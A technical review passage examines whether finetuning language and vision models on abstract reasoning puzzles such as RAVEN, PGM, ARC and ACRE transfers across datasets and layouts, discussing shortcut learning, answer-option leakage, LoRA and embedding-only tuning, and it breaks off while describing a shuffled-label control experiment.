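# Does finetuning on one abstract reasoning dataset carry over to another?

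## Abstract reasoning puzzles, finetuning and shortcuts

An abstract reasoning puzzle gives a solver a few worked examples that follow an unstated pattern and asks for the answer to a new case. Psychologists have used such puzzles since the 1930s as intelligence tests that require little language or schooling. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted them, first for programs written specially to solve them and more recently for large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text from very large collections of writing. The puzzles appeal as tests of both people and machines largely because solving them should take more than recalling a fact.

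Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular task. After finetuning on a dataset of these puzzles, a model that was previously guessing can answer almost every puzzle in that dataset correctly. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, reported gains of this kind but found that they did not necessarily transfer, meaning that training on one dataset did not necessarily improve performance on another. If the model had learned the skill the puzzles require, it should also do somewhat better on other puzzles that require the same skill. Poor transfer therefore suggests that the model may have learned something else, but whether it did depends on details of the puzzles and the training.

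### Three kinds of puzzle

Raven-style matrices are based on a test that John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed in 1936. The solver sees a pattern of figures, typically three rows of three, and picks the missing one from a set of options. RAVEN is a computer-generated dataset of such matrices. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) turned RAVEN's pictures into text so that language models could read them. In one of their puzzles, the top row has a large, a medium and a huge lime square. The middle row has a huge, a large and a medium yellow circle. The bottom row has a medium white hexagon, a huge white hexagon and a gap. Each row keeps to one shape and one colour and uses the same three sizes in some order, so the missing figure is a large white hexagon. The solver must choose it from eight hexagons of various sizes and colours.

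Chollet (2019) published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in *On the Measure of Intelligence* as a test for both people and machines. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which a transformation turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and must build the output from scratch, including its height and width. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gives a small example with three-by-three grids in which every row contains exactly one grey cell. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. The row might turn red if the grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right.

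ARC's 1,000 tasks all differ from one another, so solving one does not solve the next. For several years the corpus was very hard for the best models, but frontier models have now nearly saturated the original version, now known as ARC-AGI-1, and its makers have moved on to harder successors. The finetuning experiments of Gendron and colleagues and of Yun and colleagues, however, both used versions of LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model by present standards.

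Letter-string analogies are the simplest to write down. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed the format as a miniature world for studying how people make analogies. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) list six kinds of change in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, including deleting a doubled letter, repairing a broken sequence and sorting letters into order. A puzzle becomes harder when the second string looks less like the first. With i i j j k k l l in place of i j k l, the solver has to treat each pair as a single unit to apply the same change.

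ACRE shows groups of objects beside a light that is on or off, and the solver must work out which objects switch it on. ConceptARC (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*) is a set of hand-built, ARC-style grid puzzles in 16 groups of ten. Each group covers one concept, such as counting, sameness, or inside and outside.

### How the puzzles are scored

Chance accuracy differs across these datasets. Blind guessing gets 12.5% right among RAVEN's eight options and 33.3% among ACRE's three possible answers (on, off, undetermined). ARC and the letter strings offer no options and are usually scored by exact match, so an answer counts only if all of it is correct. A three-by-three grid in ten colours can take a billion forms, so a guess is almost never right, and a grid with eight cells right and one wrong scores zero. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid;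 the common practice now is two.

Language models can also score below chance, because they produce free text and may write something that is not among the options. Gendron and colleagues recorded 2.6% for LLaMA2 on the multiple-choice text version of RAVEN before any finetuning. A model that learned only to reply with one of the eight letters would score about 12.5%. Some of the gain from finetuning may therefore come from learning the answer format, which is a real improvement but unrelated to reasoning about the shapes.

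### Finetuning, frozen weights and LoRA

A language model computes its output from weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. To finetune it, researchers collect pairs consisting of a puzzle x and its correct answer y. The model reads the puzzle and assigns a probability to each successive piece of the answer, given the puzzle and the pieces before it. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps so as to raise the sum

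log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

over all the training pairs. The formula contains no term for the rule behind the puzzle. Whatever makes the correct answers more probable will raise the sum, and that is the root of the whole difficulty.

Full finetuning adjusts every weight. Researchers often freeze most of the weights, leaving them unchanged during training, and adjust only a smaller part. The best-known way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA*. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number. For an input x, the model then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly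 as it did before.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report up to a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable weights.

LoRA adds few parameters to a model, but it probably learns a puzzle dataset about as well as full finetuning does, so poor learning is unlikely to explain weak transfer. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and reasoning problems. LoRA matched full finetuning as long as the added matrices went into all the layers of the model. It fell behind when a dataset held more than those matrices could store. Puzzle datasets are usually small; Yun and colleagues, for instance, had 8,000 training examples for one RAVEN layout. But the comparison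 measured how well the two methods fitted their training data, so it is weaker evidence that they transfer equally well.

Yun and colleagues also tried training even less of the model. They froze everything except the embedding layer, the table that converts each piece of text into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to process.

### Rules, regularities and shortcuts

The underlying rule of a puzzle is the transformation or relation that its designer intended the solver to find. The definition has to mention the designer because a handful of examples always fits more than one rule. For example, replacing the last letter with e also changes a b c d to a b c e, but it would turn i j k l into i j k e. Lewis and Mitchell grant that these puzzles have no single correct answer, though people tend to agree on one. The ARC task with the grey cells also fits more than one rule. Two separate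 projects, RE-ARC and ARC-GEN, wrote programs that generate new examples of ARC tasks. For this task, ARC-GEN's program produces only grids three cells wide. RE-ARC's program allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. Both readings fit every example in the original task, and Beger and colleagues prefer the narrow one because, they argue, a solver would have little reason to think of the other.

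A dataset regularity is a pattern that predicts answers in one dataset without being part of the underlying rule. The hexagon puzzle contains one. Of its eight options, six are large and three are white, and no other colour appears more than once. Someone who ignored the matrix and combined the most common size with the most common colour would correctly choose the large white hexagon. This works because each wrong option differs from the right one in a single respect. One puzzle doesn't prove anything about the whole dataset, but if a program built all the option sets this way, a model could answer many puzzles correctly without reading the rows. Yun and colleagues say in a footnote that they know of defects in RAVEN and kept the original version because Gendron and colleagues had used it.

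Chollet argues that a high score is not enough to show intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill, over a range of tasks and with allowance for how hard they are to generalise to. A system can become skilled without much intelligence. His example is a lookup table that answers each new situation with the response stored for the most similar old one. With enough stored situations, the table could play any video game well, but it would be no better prepared for a different game. In his phrase, unlimited training data allows developers to "buy" skill. He separates local generalisation, which covers new cases of a known task from a known source, from broad generalisation, which extends to situations the developers did not foresee. A model that is finetuned on thousands of puzzles from one source and does well on more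 puzzles from that source has shown local generalisation. Chollet tried to prevent developers from gaining skill on ARC through extra training data by choosing tasks for which new examples would be hard to produce, but RE-ARC and ARC-GEN have since made them easy to produce for the public training tasks.

This argument has a gap if it is used to show more than Chollet intended. A model that needs 10,000 examples to learn a simple rule has learned it inefficiently and would rate poorly on his measure, but it may still have learned the rule. How much training a skill took is a separate question from what the skill consists of. Chollet allowed that learned systems might generalise more strongly, and claimed only that high skill could not show that they did.

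*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of what a model might learn in place of the rule. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails under more demanding conditions. In the terms used here, a shortcut relies on a dataset regularity and fails when that regularity is absent. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small neural network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures of the same kind easily. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to use the shapes' positions and ignore their appearance.

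A person would have gone by shape, but in the training pictures position worked equally well, and so did the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network's design therefore determined which of these guides it learned. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which treats all parts of an image alike, could not have learned the positional shortcut.

Their remedy is to test under a distribution shift, meaning that the test examples differ from the training examples. For puzzles, this could mean larger grids, new rules or a new layout. For example, Gendron and colleagues trained a model on matrices with one figure in each panel and tested it on matrices with four.

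### Largest or last

In a hypothetical example, a program prints lists of four different numbers, and the task is to output the largest. By mistake, the program always puts the largest number last. It prints 3, 1, 4, 8 with the answer 8, then 6, 2, 5, 9 with the answer 9, and so on for 11,000 lists. A researcher sets aside 1,000 of these lists at random for testing and finetunes a model on the other 10,000.

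One solver always outputs the largest number in a list, and another always outputs the last. Both score 100% on the training lists and on the 1,000 held-out lists, because the program that generated all of them only prints lists whose largest number comes last. The random split only decides which lists are held out, so the two solvers would give identical answers on a held-out test of any size from that program. A perfect score is equally probable whether a solver uses "largest" or "last", so observing one cannot shift the odds between them.

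A single list whose largest number isn't last is enough to distinguish the two solvers. Given 9, 2, 5, 4, the solver that picks the largest number outputs 9, while the one that picks the last number outputs 4. If the four numbers are in random order, the largest comes last in 6 of the 24 possible orderings, so always picking the last number scores 25%.

| Test lists | "Largest" | "Last" |
|---|---|---|
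| Four numbers, held out from the same program | 100% | 100% |
| Ten numbers, largest still at the end | 100% | 100% |
| Four numbers in random order | 100% | 25% |
| Ten numbers in random order | 100% | 10% |

The shortcut still works on the lists of ten that have the largest number at the end. These lists are longer than any in training, so they count as a distribution shift, and a researcher might well be misled into reporting that the model generalises to longer lists. A shift can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the regularity the shortcut depends on. If a second dataset happens to share that regularity, the model will transfer to it very well, but the result won't show whether the model learned the rule.

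Real datasets are rarely this clean. Suppose the program puts the largest number somewhere other than last in 2% of its lists. A held-out test from the same source can now distinguish the solvers in principle, since the one that picks the last number scores 98% and the one that picks the largest scores 100%. In practice, most people would attribute the missing two points to ordinary error rather than suspect that the model wasn't comparing the numbers at all.

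An intermediate score is harder to interpret. Suppose a finetuned model scores 100% on the held-out lists and 70% on lists of four in random order. It might be finding the largest number on 60% of the lists and taking the last one on the other 40%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Or it might always look for the largest number but make mistakes when that number is in an unfamiliar place. The invented test changed only the order, but between RAVEN and ARC, or even between two layouts of RAVEN, the length of the text, the number of objects to track and sometimes the form of the answer all change at once. Any of these changes could lower the score of a model that had learned the intended rule, so a drop on a second dataset doesn't by itself show that the model learned a shortcut on the first.

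## Raven-style puzzles: near-perfect scores that fall on new layouts

Years before anyone finetuned a language model on Raven-style matrices, researchers trained image networks on them and tested the networks on unfamiliar kinds of matrices. Most of these networks were trained from scratch rather than finetuned, but their high scores raised the same doubt about whether the skill would carry over.

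### Leaving rules out of the training set

Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) tackled this in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* by controlling exactly which rules appeared in training. They wrote a program that builds matrices from explicit rules and called the resulting dataset Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM).

Each rule in PGM is a triple made up of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. The five relations are progression, AND, OR, XOR and consistent union. In a progression, a value rises along a row or column. Under AND, OR and XOR, the third panel combines the first two. With XOR, a shape appears in the third panel if it appears in exactly one of the others. In a consistent union, the panels divide a common set of values among them in any order, like the three sizes in the hexagon puzzle. The objects are shapes and lines, and the attributes are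 size, type, colour, position and number. So [progression, shape, colour] means that the shapes' shade of grey becomes more intense from panel to panel. Only 29 triples are workable (there is no natural progression of line types, for instance), and each matrix follows one to four of them. An attribute without a rule either stays the same throughout the matrix or varies at random to distract the solver.

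Barrett and colleagues made eight versions of the dataset, each with 1.2 million training puzzles. In the neutral version, the training and test puzzles draw on all the rules. In each of the others, every test puzzle involves something that the training puzzles lack. In one version, no training puzzle has a rule about the colour of shapes, but every test puzzle has at least one. Another holds out 7 of the 29 triples, though their relations, objects and attributes appear in other triples during training. Holding out pairs of triples is milder still, since both triples appear in training, but never in the same matrix.

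The best of the networks they tried was one they designed themselves, the Wild Relation Network. It places each of the eight options in the gap in turn and gives it a score. To score option k, it takes that option together with the eight visible panels, compares every pair of panels y and z with a small network g, adds up the results and passes the total to a second small network f:

score(k) = f( Σ g(y, z) )

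The network picks the answer with the highest score. Barrett and colleagues also trained a second set of these networks to identify the rules as well as the answer. Their training minimised the error on the answer plus β times the error on a checklist of 12 items (the relations, objects and attributes present in the puzzle), with β = 10. In the table below, "familiar" means unseen puzzles that follow the same restrictions as the training set. Chance accuracy is 12.5%.

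| Version of PGM | What is new in the test puzzles | Familiar | Test | Familiar, also naming rules | Test, also naming rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Interpolation | Sizes and shades between the trained ones | 79.0% | 64.4% | 92.3% | 67.4% |
| Attribute pairs | Two known attributes with rules in one matrix | 46.7% | 27.2% | 73.4% | 51.7% |
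| Triple pairs | Two known triples in one matrix | 63.9% | 41.9% | 74.5% | 56.3% |
| Triples | A new triple of known parts | 63.4% | 19.0% | 80.0% | 20.1% |
| Line type | Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 78.1% | 16.4% |
| Shape colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 85.2% | 13.0% |
| Extrapolation | Sizes and shades above the trained range | 69.3% | 17.2% | 93.6% | 15.5% |

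The network's score fell by about 20 points on new pairings of familiar triples and by 44 points on new triples. It did no better than guessing on puzzles with a rule about the colour of shapes, an attribute held out of training. Naming the rules helped a great deal with new pairings. On shape colour, it raised the score on familiar puzzles by 26 points but the test score by only half a point, so almost none of the improvement carried over to the held-out attribute.

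Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it with the colour of shapes. That is probably right, but the comparison is a little unfair to the network. The colour of shapes never mattered in its training puzzles, and varied at random wherever it served as a distraction, so the network could have learned to ignore it without losing accuracy. The chance-level score shows that the network failed to transfer XOR to shape colour, but a network with no experience of shape colour might have done better, because this one had trained on a million puzzles in which it was irrelevant.

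The network seems to fail at extrapolation for a different reason. The test puzzles use the same rules as the interpolation version, where it did fairly well, so Barrett and colleagues suspect that it could not perceive sizes and shades outside the range it had seen. It might have learned the rules and still failed. DeepMind's blog post about the work, *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, warns against drawing universal conclusions about generalisation from such mixed results.

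Later networks improved on some of these scores but not others. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey by Mikołaj Małkiński and Jacek Mańdziuk, gathers results for 32 methods, only nine of which had scores for all eight versions. The best of the nine reached 79.6% on new attribute pairs, compared with 27.2% for the original network. On shape colour, all nine scored between 12.5% and 16.9%, including one that solved 98.3% of the familiar puzzles.

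A high score on the neutral version also doesn't guarantee high scores on the others. The network in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) reached 98.0% on the neutral version, far above the original network's 62.6%, but scored slightly below the original on interpolation (57.8%) and extrapolation (14.9%). Its developers tuned its settings only for the neutral version, so other settings might improve the other two scores.

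### What RAVEN's answer options give away

RAVEN appeared in 2019, a year after PGM. Most later work used it because it is far smaller, with 70,000 matrices divided equally among seven layouts. One layout has a single centred figure. Others have two figures side by side, one above the other, or one inside the other, and some have grids with four or nine positions.

RAVEN's answer options also give clues to the correct answer, as in the hexagon puzzle. Several researchers trained context-blind networks, which see the eight options but not the matrix. Without such clues, these networks should score 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. According to the survey, one scored 71.9% and two others 94.2%, while people who saw the whole puzzle averaged 84.4%. One of the networks, CoPINet, scored higher without the matrix (94.2%) than with it (91.4%). Barrett and colleagues' context-blind network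 scored 22.4% on the neutral version of PGM, so PGM's options also leak information, but much less.

*Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) describes how two groups independently found the fault and rebuilt the answer sets without changing the matrices. In the repaired version called I-RAVEN, a program starts from the right answer, picks three attributes and chooses one wrong value for each. The eight options are the eight possible combinations of right and wrong values. Each right value appears in four options and each wrong value in the other four, so counting values doesn't reveal the answer. Context-blind networks score between 12.2% and 14.2% on I-RAVEN. CoPINet, which takes the matrix as input, scores 46.1%, so it can learn something from the rows, but much less than its 91.4% on the original suggested.

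Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024), in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, used the repaired answer sets to repeat the held-out attribute test on 13 networks, most of them more recent than Barrett and colleagues' own. In one of their ten versions, colour stays constant along each row in every training puzzle but follows another rule in the test puzzles. The best network scored 70.0% on that version. The best scores were 65.6% when the rule changed for size instead, 49.5% for type of shape, and 32.0% for colour and type together. On ordinary I-RAVEN, the best score was 90.9%.

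These results look much better than PGM's partly because I-RAVEN's answer options inflate the scores. Suppose a network handles every other attribute perfectly but can't use colour at all. If colour is one of the three attributes that differ among the eight options, the other two attributes narrow the choice to two options, and a guess is right half the time. If colour isn't one of the three, the network can find the answer without it. So a network that can't use one attribute can still score 50% or more, and one that can't use two can score 25% or more. The best scores on shape type (49.5%) and on colour and type together (32.0%) aren't far from those figures. Real networks also make mistakes on the other attributes, so some of them may have occasionally applied a known rule to the new attribute, but the scores alone are weak evidence of it.

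Małkiński and Mańdziuk also ran a more forgiving test of transfer. They added a pattern of lines, with its own rule, to ordinary I-RAVEN puzzles and checked whether networks already trained on I-RAVEN would learn the new puzzles from fewer examples. With a 64th of the training set, about 650 puzzles, earlier training on I-RAVEN added 50.6 points to one network's accuracy, between 23 and 35 points to that of three others, and less than 15 points to that of the remaining five. With the full training set, it still added 6 to 21 points for the four that had gained most. This is real and useful transfer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the networks applied old rules to lines. Each new puzzle still contains a whole I-RAVEN puzzle, so a network that can already solve that part has fewer options left to choose from.

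Puzzles can also keep the same rules but arrange the figures differently, which tests a different kind of transfer. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Neural Networks* (2020) reports a network trained only on matrices with a single centred figure. It scored 60.8% on more of those, 43.7% on matrices with two figures side by side, 43.7% on one figure inside another and 41.4% on one above another. The loss was only about four points when a network trained on one of the side-by-side and one-above-another layouts was tested on the other, which is the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees. A network trained on all seven layouts scored 89.5% on single figures, but it also trained on seven times as many puzzles.

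These scores are hard to interpret because they all come from the original RAVEN, which has faulty answer sets in every layout. A network that had learned to look for the most common values among the options could do the same on a new layout and keep a good part of its score.

### A language model on RAVEN in words and letters

Gendron and colleagues ran the layout test on language models as part of a benchmark of seven datasets. RAVEN includes a structured description of every panel, which they wrote out in two notations. In the text version, the first panel of the hexagon puzzle contains "a large lime square rotated at 180 degrees". In the symbolic version, the same square is (D, D, C, H), where the letters stand for its size, colour, shape and angle. The answer to the puzzle is (D, J, E, B).

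They finetuned LLaMA2 with LoRA on about 9,000 matrices, each with one figure per panel and eight options, in three passes. They trained one copy of the model on the text and another on the symbols. Because the training and test puzzles might share patterns unrelated to the rules, they built two further test sets. One has four figures in each panel, and the other has a small figure inside a big one. All the shapes and colours had appeared in training. The results are below, with chance again at 12.5%.

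| Model | One figure, text | One figure, symbols | Four figures, text | Four figures, symbols | Nested, text | Nested, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 before finetuning | 13.5% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Finetuned on text | 97.7% | 69.4% | 55.7% | 52.2% | 53.6% | 8.5% |
| Finetuned on symbols | 96.5% | 93.8% | 49.8% | 44.2% | 76.7% | 6.4% |

The top row of the table doesn't match the paper's main comparison of models, where Gendron and colleagues give LLaMA2 2.6% on the single-figure text puzzles and 14.9% on the symbolic ones. They don't explain the difference. The table's figures are the better baseline because the paper presents them alongside the finetuned models' scores, but an 11-point discrepancy for the same model is a reason not to rely on small gaps. Each score also comes from a single run.

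Gendron and colleagues conclude that finetuning made the model largely indifferent to notation but "does not transfer other abstract reasoning abilities". In the appendix the claim is softer: finetuning does not transfer "most of" them. The peer-reviewed version by Gendron and colleagues keeps the stronger wording, and on Gendron's own project page the summary is that finetuning improves performance without leading to better generalisation. (A workshop version has the more cautious title *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners Yet*.)

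The table shows partial transfer, which doesn't support the stronger wording. Of the finetuned models' eight scores on new layouts, six lie between 44.2% and 76.7%. Chance is 12.5%, and the untuned model never scored above 12.1% on the same puzzles. The finetuned models' scores fell a great deal when the layout changed, but the models kept part of their gain. That gain can't have come entirely from learning the answer format, since that alone would only have raised the scores to about chance.

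A model that had learned the single-figure rules and could apply them to two figures separately should have done better on nested figures. If it got each figure right 97.7% of the time, it would get both right about 95% of the time. The text-tuned model scored 53.6%, a gap too large for ordinary slips to explain.

The two scores below chance need a different explanation. The model finetuned on symbols got 76.7% of the nested puzzles right in words and 6.4% in symbols, the notation it had trained on. It could evidently handle the nested layout, at least when it could read the puzzle. Invalid answers may well be the cause, as they are for untuned models, but Gendron and colleagues don't report how many the finetuned models gave. Or the unfamiliar symbols may have drawn the model towards particular wrong options. In either case, 6.4% is poor evidence about reasoning, because a model picking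 valid letters at random would have scored twice as much.

### What the model carried to the new layouts

Gendron and colleagues used the original RAVEN, where networks that never see the matrix can reach 94.2% from the answer options alone. The model's 97.7% on single figures is only a little higher, so we can't conclude that it learned the rules and applied them imperfectly to the new layouts.

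The second printed multiple-choice puzzle, whose answer is a large red triangle, follows the same pattern as the hexagon one. Seven of its eight options are large, five are red and five are triangles. A solver can find the right answer by taking the most common size, colour and shape among the options, without looking at the rows. Two puzzles are a tiny sample, but they are what we would expect given the results for context-blind networks.

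If the new layouts have the same fault, a model could have carried over this shortcut instead of a rule. The shortcut might have carried over imperfectly, because options with four figures have many more words to count, and that would also produce a partial drop.

The text-tuned model scored 69.4% on single figures written in symbols, which it had never trained on, so its method didn't depend on English words like "large" and "hexagon". But a model relying on the shortcut would have passed this test too, because the most common letter in each place among the eight options is as easy to find as the most common adjective.

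Gendron and colleagues could have prevented the shortcut, because their benchmark includes a version of RAVEN without options, in which the model has to write out the missing panel itself. But they finetuned only on the version with options. Among the untuned models they tested, GPT-4 did best, scoring 69.7% on the text puzzles with options and 41.0% without.

The drop might also make the model look worse than it was. Gendron and colleagues describe the puzzles in both new layouts as compositions of rules for single figures. This is fair for nested figures, since each figure can follow rules of the kind the model had trained on. It doesn't fully fit the four-figure puzzles if they come from RAVEN's two-by-two grid, as they probably do. In that grid, a rule can govern the number or position of figures, and neither can change in the training puzzles, where every panel has one figure in the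 middle. A model that had mastered every rule in its training set would still meet new ones, and failing on those would not show that it couldn't combine the rules it knew.

The results also depended on the model. The original LLaMA, finetuned on the same text puzzles, reached only 55.8% on single figures. On the new layouts in text, it scored 5.0% with four figures and 0.0% with nested ones. LLaMA2 is the same size and was finetuned the same way but did better on the new layouts, so the original LLaMA's near-total failure to transfer can't be a general result of training on these puzzles.

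### The same experiment on ARC, ACRE and pointer puzzles

Gendron and colleagues repeated the finetuning on three other datasets, with very different outcomes. Finetuning on about 400 ARC training tasks raised LLaMA2's accuracy only from 0.5% to 1.0% and LLaMA's from 1.0% to 1.8%. LLaMA2's improvement amounts to about two more correct answers on 419 test tasks, though the paper correctly describes the accuracy as almost doubling. These gains were too small for anyone to study whether they transferred.

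On ACRE, the puzzle about which objects switch on a light, LLaMA2 by contrast kept its accuracy on two shifted tests. After finetuning on 24,000 examples in text, it scored 99.7% on the ordinary test, where chance is 33.3%. It scored 100% on a test with new combinations of familiar properties, such as red metal cylinders when the training examples had included red things, metal things and cylinders but never all three properties together. It scored 99.4% on a test where the light was on in four of the worked examples instead of three. So the gains from finetuning sometimes survive a shift completely. These shifts were mild, however, and a shortcut that didn't depend on particular objects or on the number of lit examples would have survived them too. When the notation changed, the model did worse, scoring 66.2% on the symbolic version.

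Pointer-Value Retrieval (PVR) is the most informative of the three. Each example is a list of digits. The first digit is a pointer that gives the answer's position among the remaining digits, counting from zero. In 3, 4, 9, 7, 1, 8, the pointer is 3 and the remaining digits are 4, 9, 7, 1, 8, so the answer is 1. The prompt gives a few solved lists and then a new one. After finetuning on 1,000 puzzles, LLaMA2 got 72.8% right.

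Gendron and colleagues then tested two kinds of shift. For the first, they kept certain digits out of certain positions during training and put them there in the test. Accuracy barely changed, at 70.8%. It should have dropped sharply if LLaMA2 had memorised which digits tend to appear in which positions, so the result is decent evidence that the model had learned to follow the pointer.

The second shift changed the task to adding the digit at the pointer to the one after it and keeping only the last digit of the sum. The solved lists in the prompt followed the new rule. Accuracy fell to 9.8%, and was 10.0% when the sum included a third digit. Gendron and colleagues interpret this as the same failure to transfer that they found on RAVEN. With ten possible digits, both scores look like pure guessing.

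But a model that had learned the original rule perfectly and kept using it should also score about that. It would answer with the digit at the pointer, which is still correct whenever the next digit is 0, about one time in ten. The same proportion holds for the sum of three digits. Every training puzzle used the same rule, so the model could do well without using the solved lists, and finetuning did not push it to use them. A score of 9.8% is therefore compatible with having learned no rule and with having learned one rule too firmly. The wrong answers would distinguish the two, since a model stuck on the old rule would keep giving the digit at the pointer, but Gendron and colleagues report only how many answers were right.

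## Tuning only the input layer, and a control with shuffled answers

LoRA can change every layer of a network, so the scores of Gendron and colleagues' finetuned models don't show which part of the network learned what. Yun and colleagues narrowed this down by training only the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers. They also trained a copy of the model on puzzles with shuffled answers, to see how much of the benefit depended on correct answers.

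### Repeating the untuned test

They first repeated the earlier tests on the chat version of LLaMA2, without any finetuning. The table shows some of the results. In the list puzzles, the model has to infer how one list of numbers turns into another.

| Puzzles | Chance | Gendron and colleagues | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE, text | 33.3% | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| ACRE, symbols | 33.3% | 0.3% | 38.1% |
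| RAVEN with options, text | 12.5% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| RAVEN with options, symbols | 12.5% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Pointer-Value Retrieval | 10% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| List puzzles | near 0% | 10.8% | 26.4% |
| ARC | near 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

These scores are still poor, and Yun and colleagues agree that the untuned model does badly. But several of the scores rose by more than 15 points on the same puzzles. Yun and colleagues attribute the differences on the pointer and list puzzles to the parser, the program that picks an answer out of the model's reply. The even larger differences on ACRE may have the same cause.

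The new RAVEN scores of 12.9% and 11.4% are close to the 13.5% and 11.4% that Gendron and colleagues list next to their finetuned models. This suggests that the untuned model was guessing on RAVEN, and that chance is the right baseline for measuring what finetuning added.

### What the embedding layer can learn

LLaMA2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its embedding table has one row of 4,096 numbers for each. To process "a large lime square", the model looks up the row for each token and passes the rows on to the rest of the network. If E is the table and F is everything after it, the model computes

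F( E[x₁], E[x₂], …, E[xₙ] )

for a puzzle made up of tokens x₁ to xₙ. LoRA changes F. Yun and colleagues left F alone and trained only E, which holds about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the model.

The embedding table's row for "large" is the same wherever the word occurs, whether in the first panel or the last answer option. The table therefore can't compare two panels or detect that a row of the matrix still lacks a large figure. Only the frozen layers can do that. So if a model with tuned embeddings solves a puzzle by comparing panels, its frozen layers must already have been capable of that comparison, given suitable embeddings.

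Yun and colleagues trained only the embedding table for up to 50 passes through the data on each of four datasets and compared the results with LoRA. On the text versions of ACRE and RAVEN, the model scored perfectly with LoRA and about as well when only the embeddings were trained. They caution that the text versions may be easier than the original pictures. On ARC, scores stayed low with both methods, which they attribute to the tasks' complexity and length, since three quarters of the ARC examples are longer than 2,000 tokens.

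They conclude that much of what a language model can do carries over to very different tasks if the input is adapted. But frozen layers can do a surprising amount without any training, so these abilities may not have come from learning language. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, took small networks with the same general design as a language model, set their internal weights at random and left those weights untrained. When they trained only the input embeddings, the networks added ten-digit numbers, checked whether parentheses balanced and looked up a value by its marker in a long list with 100% accuracy. The networks failed at addition modulo 199, with 68.3% accuracy on the training problems and 1.2% on new ones.

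A random network hasn't learned addition in any ordinary sense. Zhong and Andreas explain that training the embeddings steers the network's internal activity into a small region where its fixed weights happen to carry out the right computation. LLaMA2's tuned embeddings might similarly select a useful computation from the many that a large network can perform. Success with tuned embeddings is therefore weak evidence about what the frozen layers learned beforehand. However, Zhong and Andreas used networks with only two layers and much simpler tasks, so their result doesn't show that a random network could solve RAVEN.

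Repeating the experiment with random frozen layers would show how much the result depends on language training. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) made this comparison with GPT-2, an early language model, in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze its main layers and trained new input and output layers, along with a few small components in between. On restoring masked bit strings, the version trained on language scored 100% and the random version 75.8%. The scores were 98.0% and 91.7% on handwritten digits, and 38.4% and 34.3% on nested list operations. Language training helped, but the random networks scored at least three-quarters as high on all three tasks. Yun and colleagues report no such comparison for LLaMA2, so we don't know how much of its near-perfect RAVEN score depended on language training.

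### From single figures to new layouts

Yun and colleagues then tested whether embeddings tuned on one layout of the original RAVEN, with its defects uncorrected, would help with another. They first tuned the embedding table on matrices with a single figure in each panel, then for another 500 steps on a limited number of puzzles from a new layout, either the two-by-two grid or one figure inside another. For comparison, they tuned the original LLaMA2 directly on the new layouts.

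After tuning on single-figure puzzles, 80 puzzles from a new layout were enough for the model to rival the original LLaMA2 tuned on all 8,000, although it had more training overall. This test is also easier than Gendron and colleagues' own, which allowed no training on the new layouts.

The model might have needed so few examples because it had already learned the rules. A progression in size works in much the same way for a figure in the centre and a figure inside another, so a model that knew the rule would only have to learn where to apply it. To check this, Yun and colleagues ran a shuffled-label control, in which they tuned another copy of the embedding table on the same single-figure puzzles with the answers randomly reassigned. The hexagon puzzle, for example, might come with the answer to a puzzle about red triangles.

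If the answers are spread evenly over eight options, about 1,000 of 8,000 shuffled answers will still be right by chance. But each wrong option will come up as often as the right one, so nothing in the matrix helps to predict the answer. A model can memorise the answers to individual puzzles, but it can't learn the underlying rule from them. Shuffling doesn't change the wording, the length of the puzzles or the set of possible answers.

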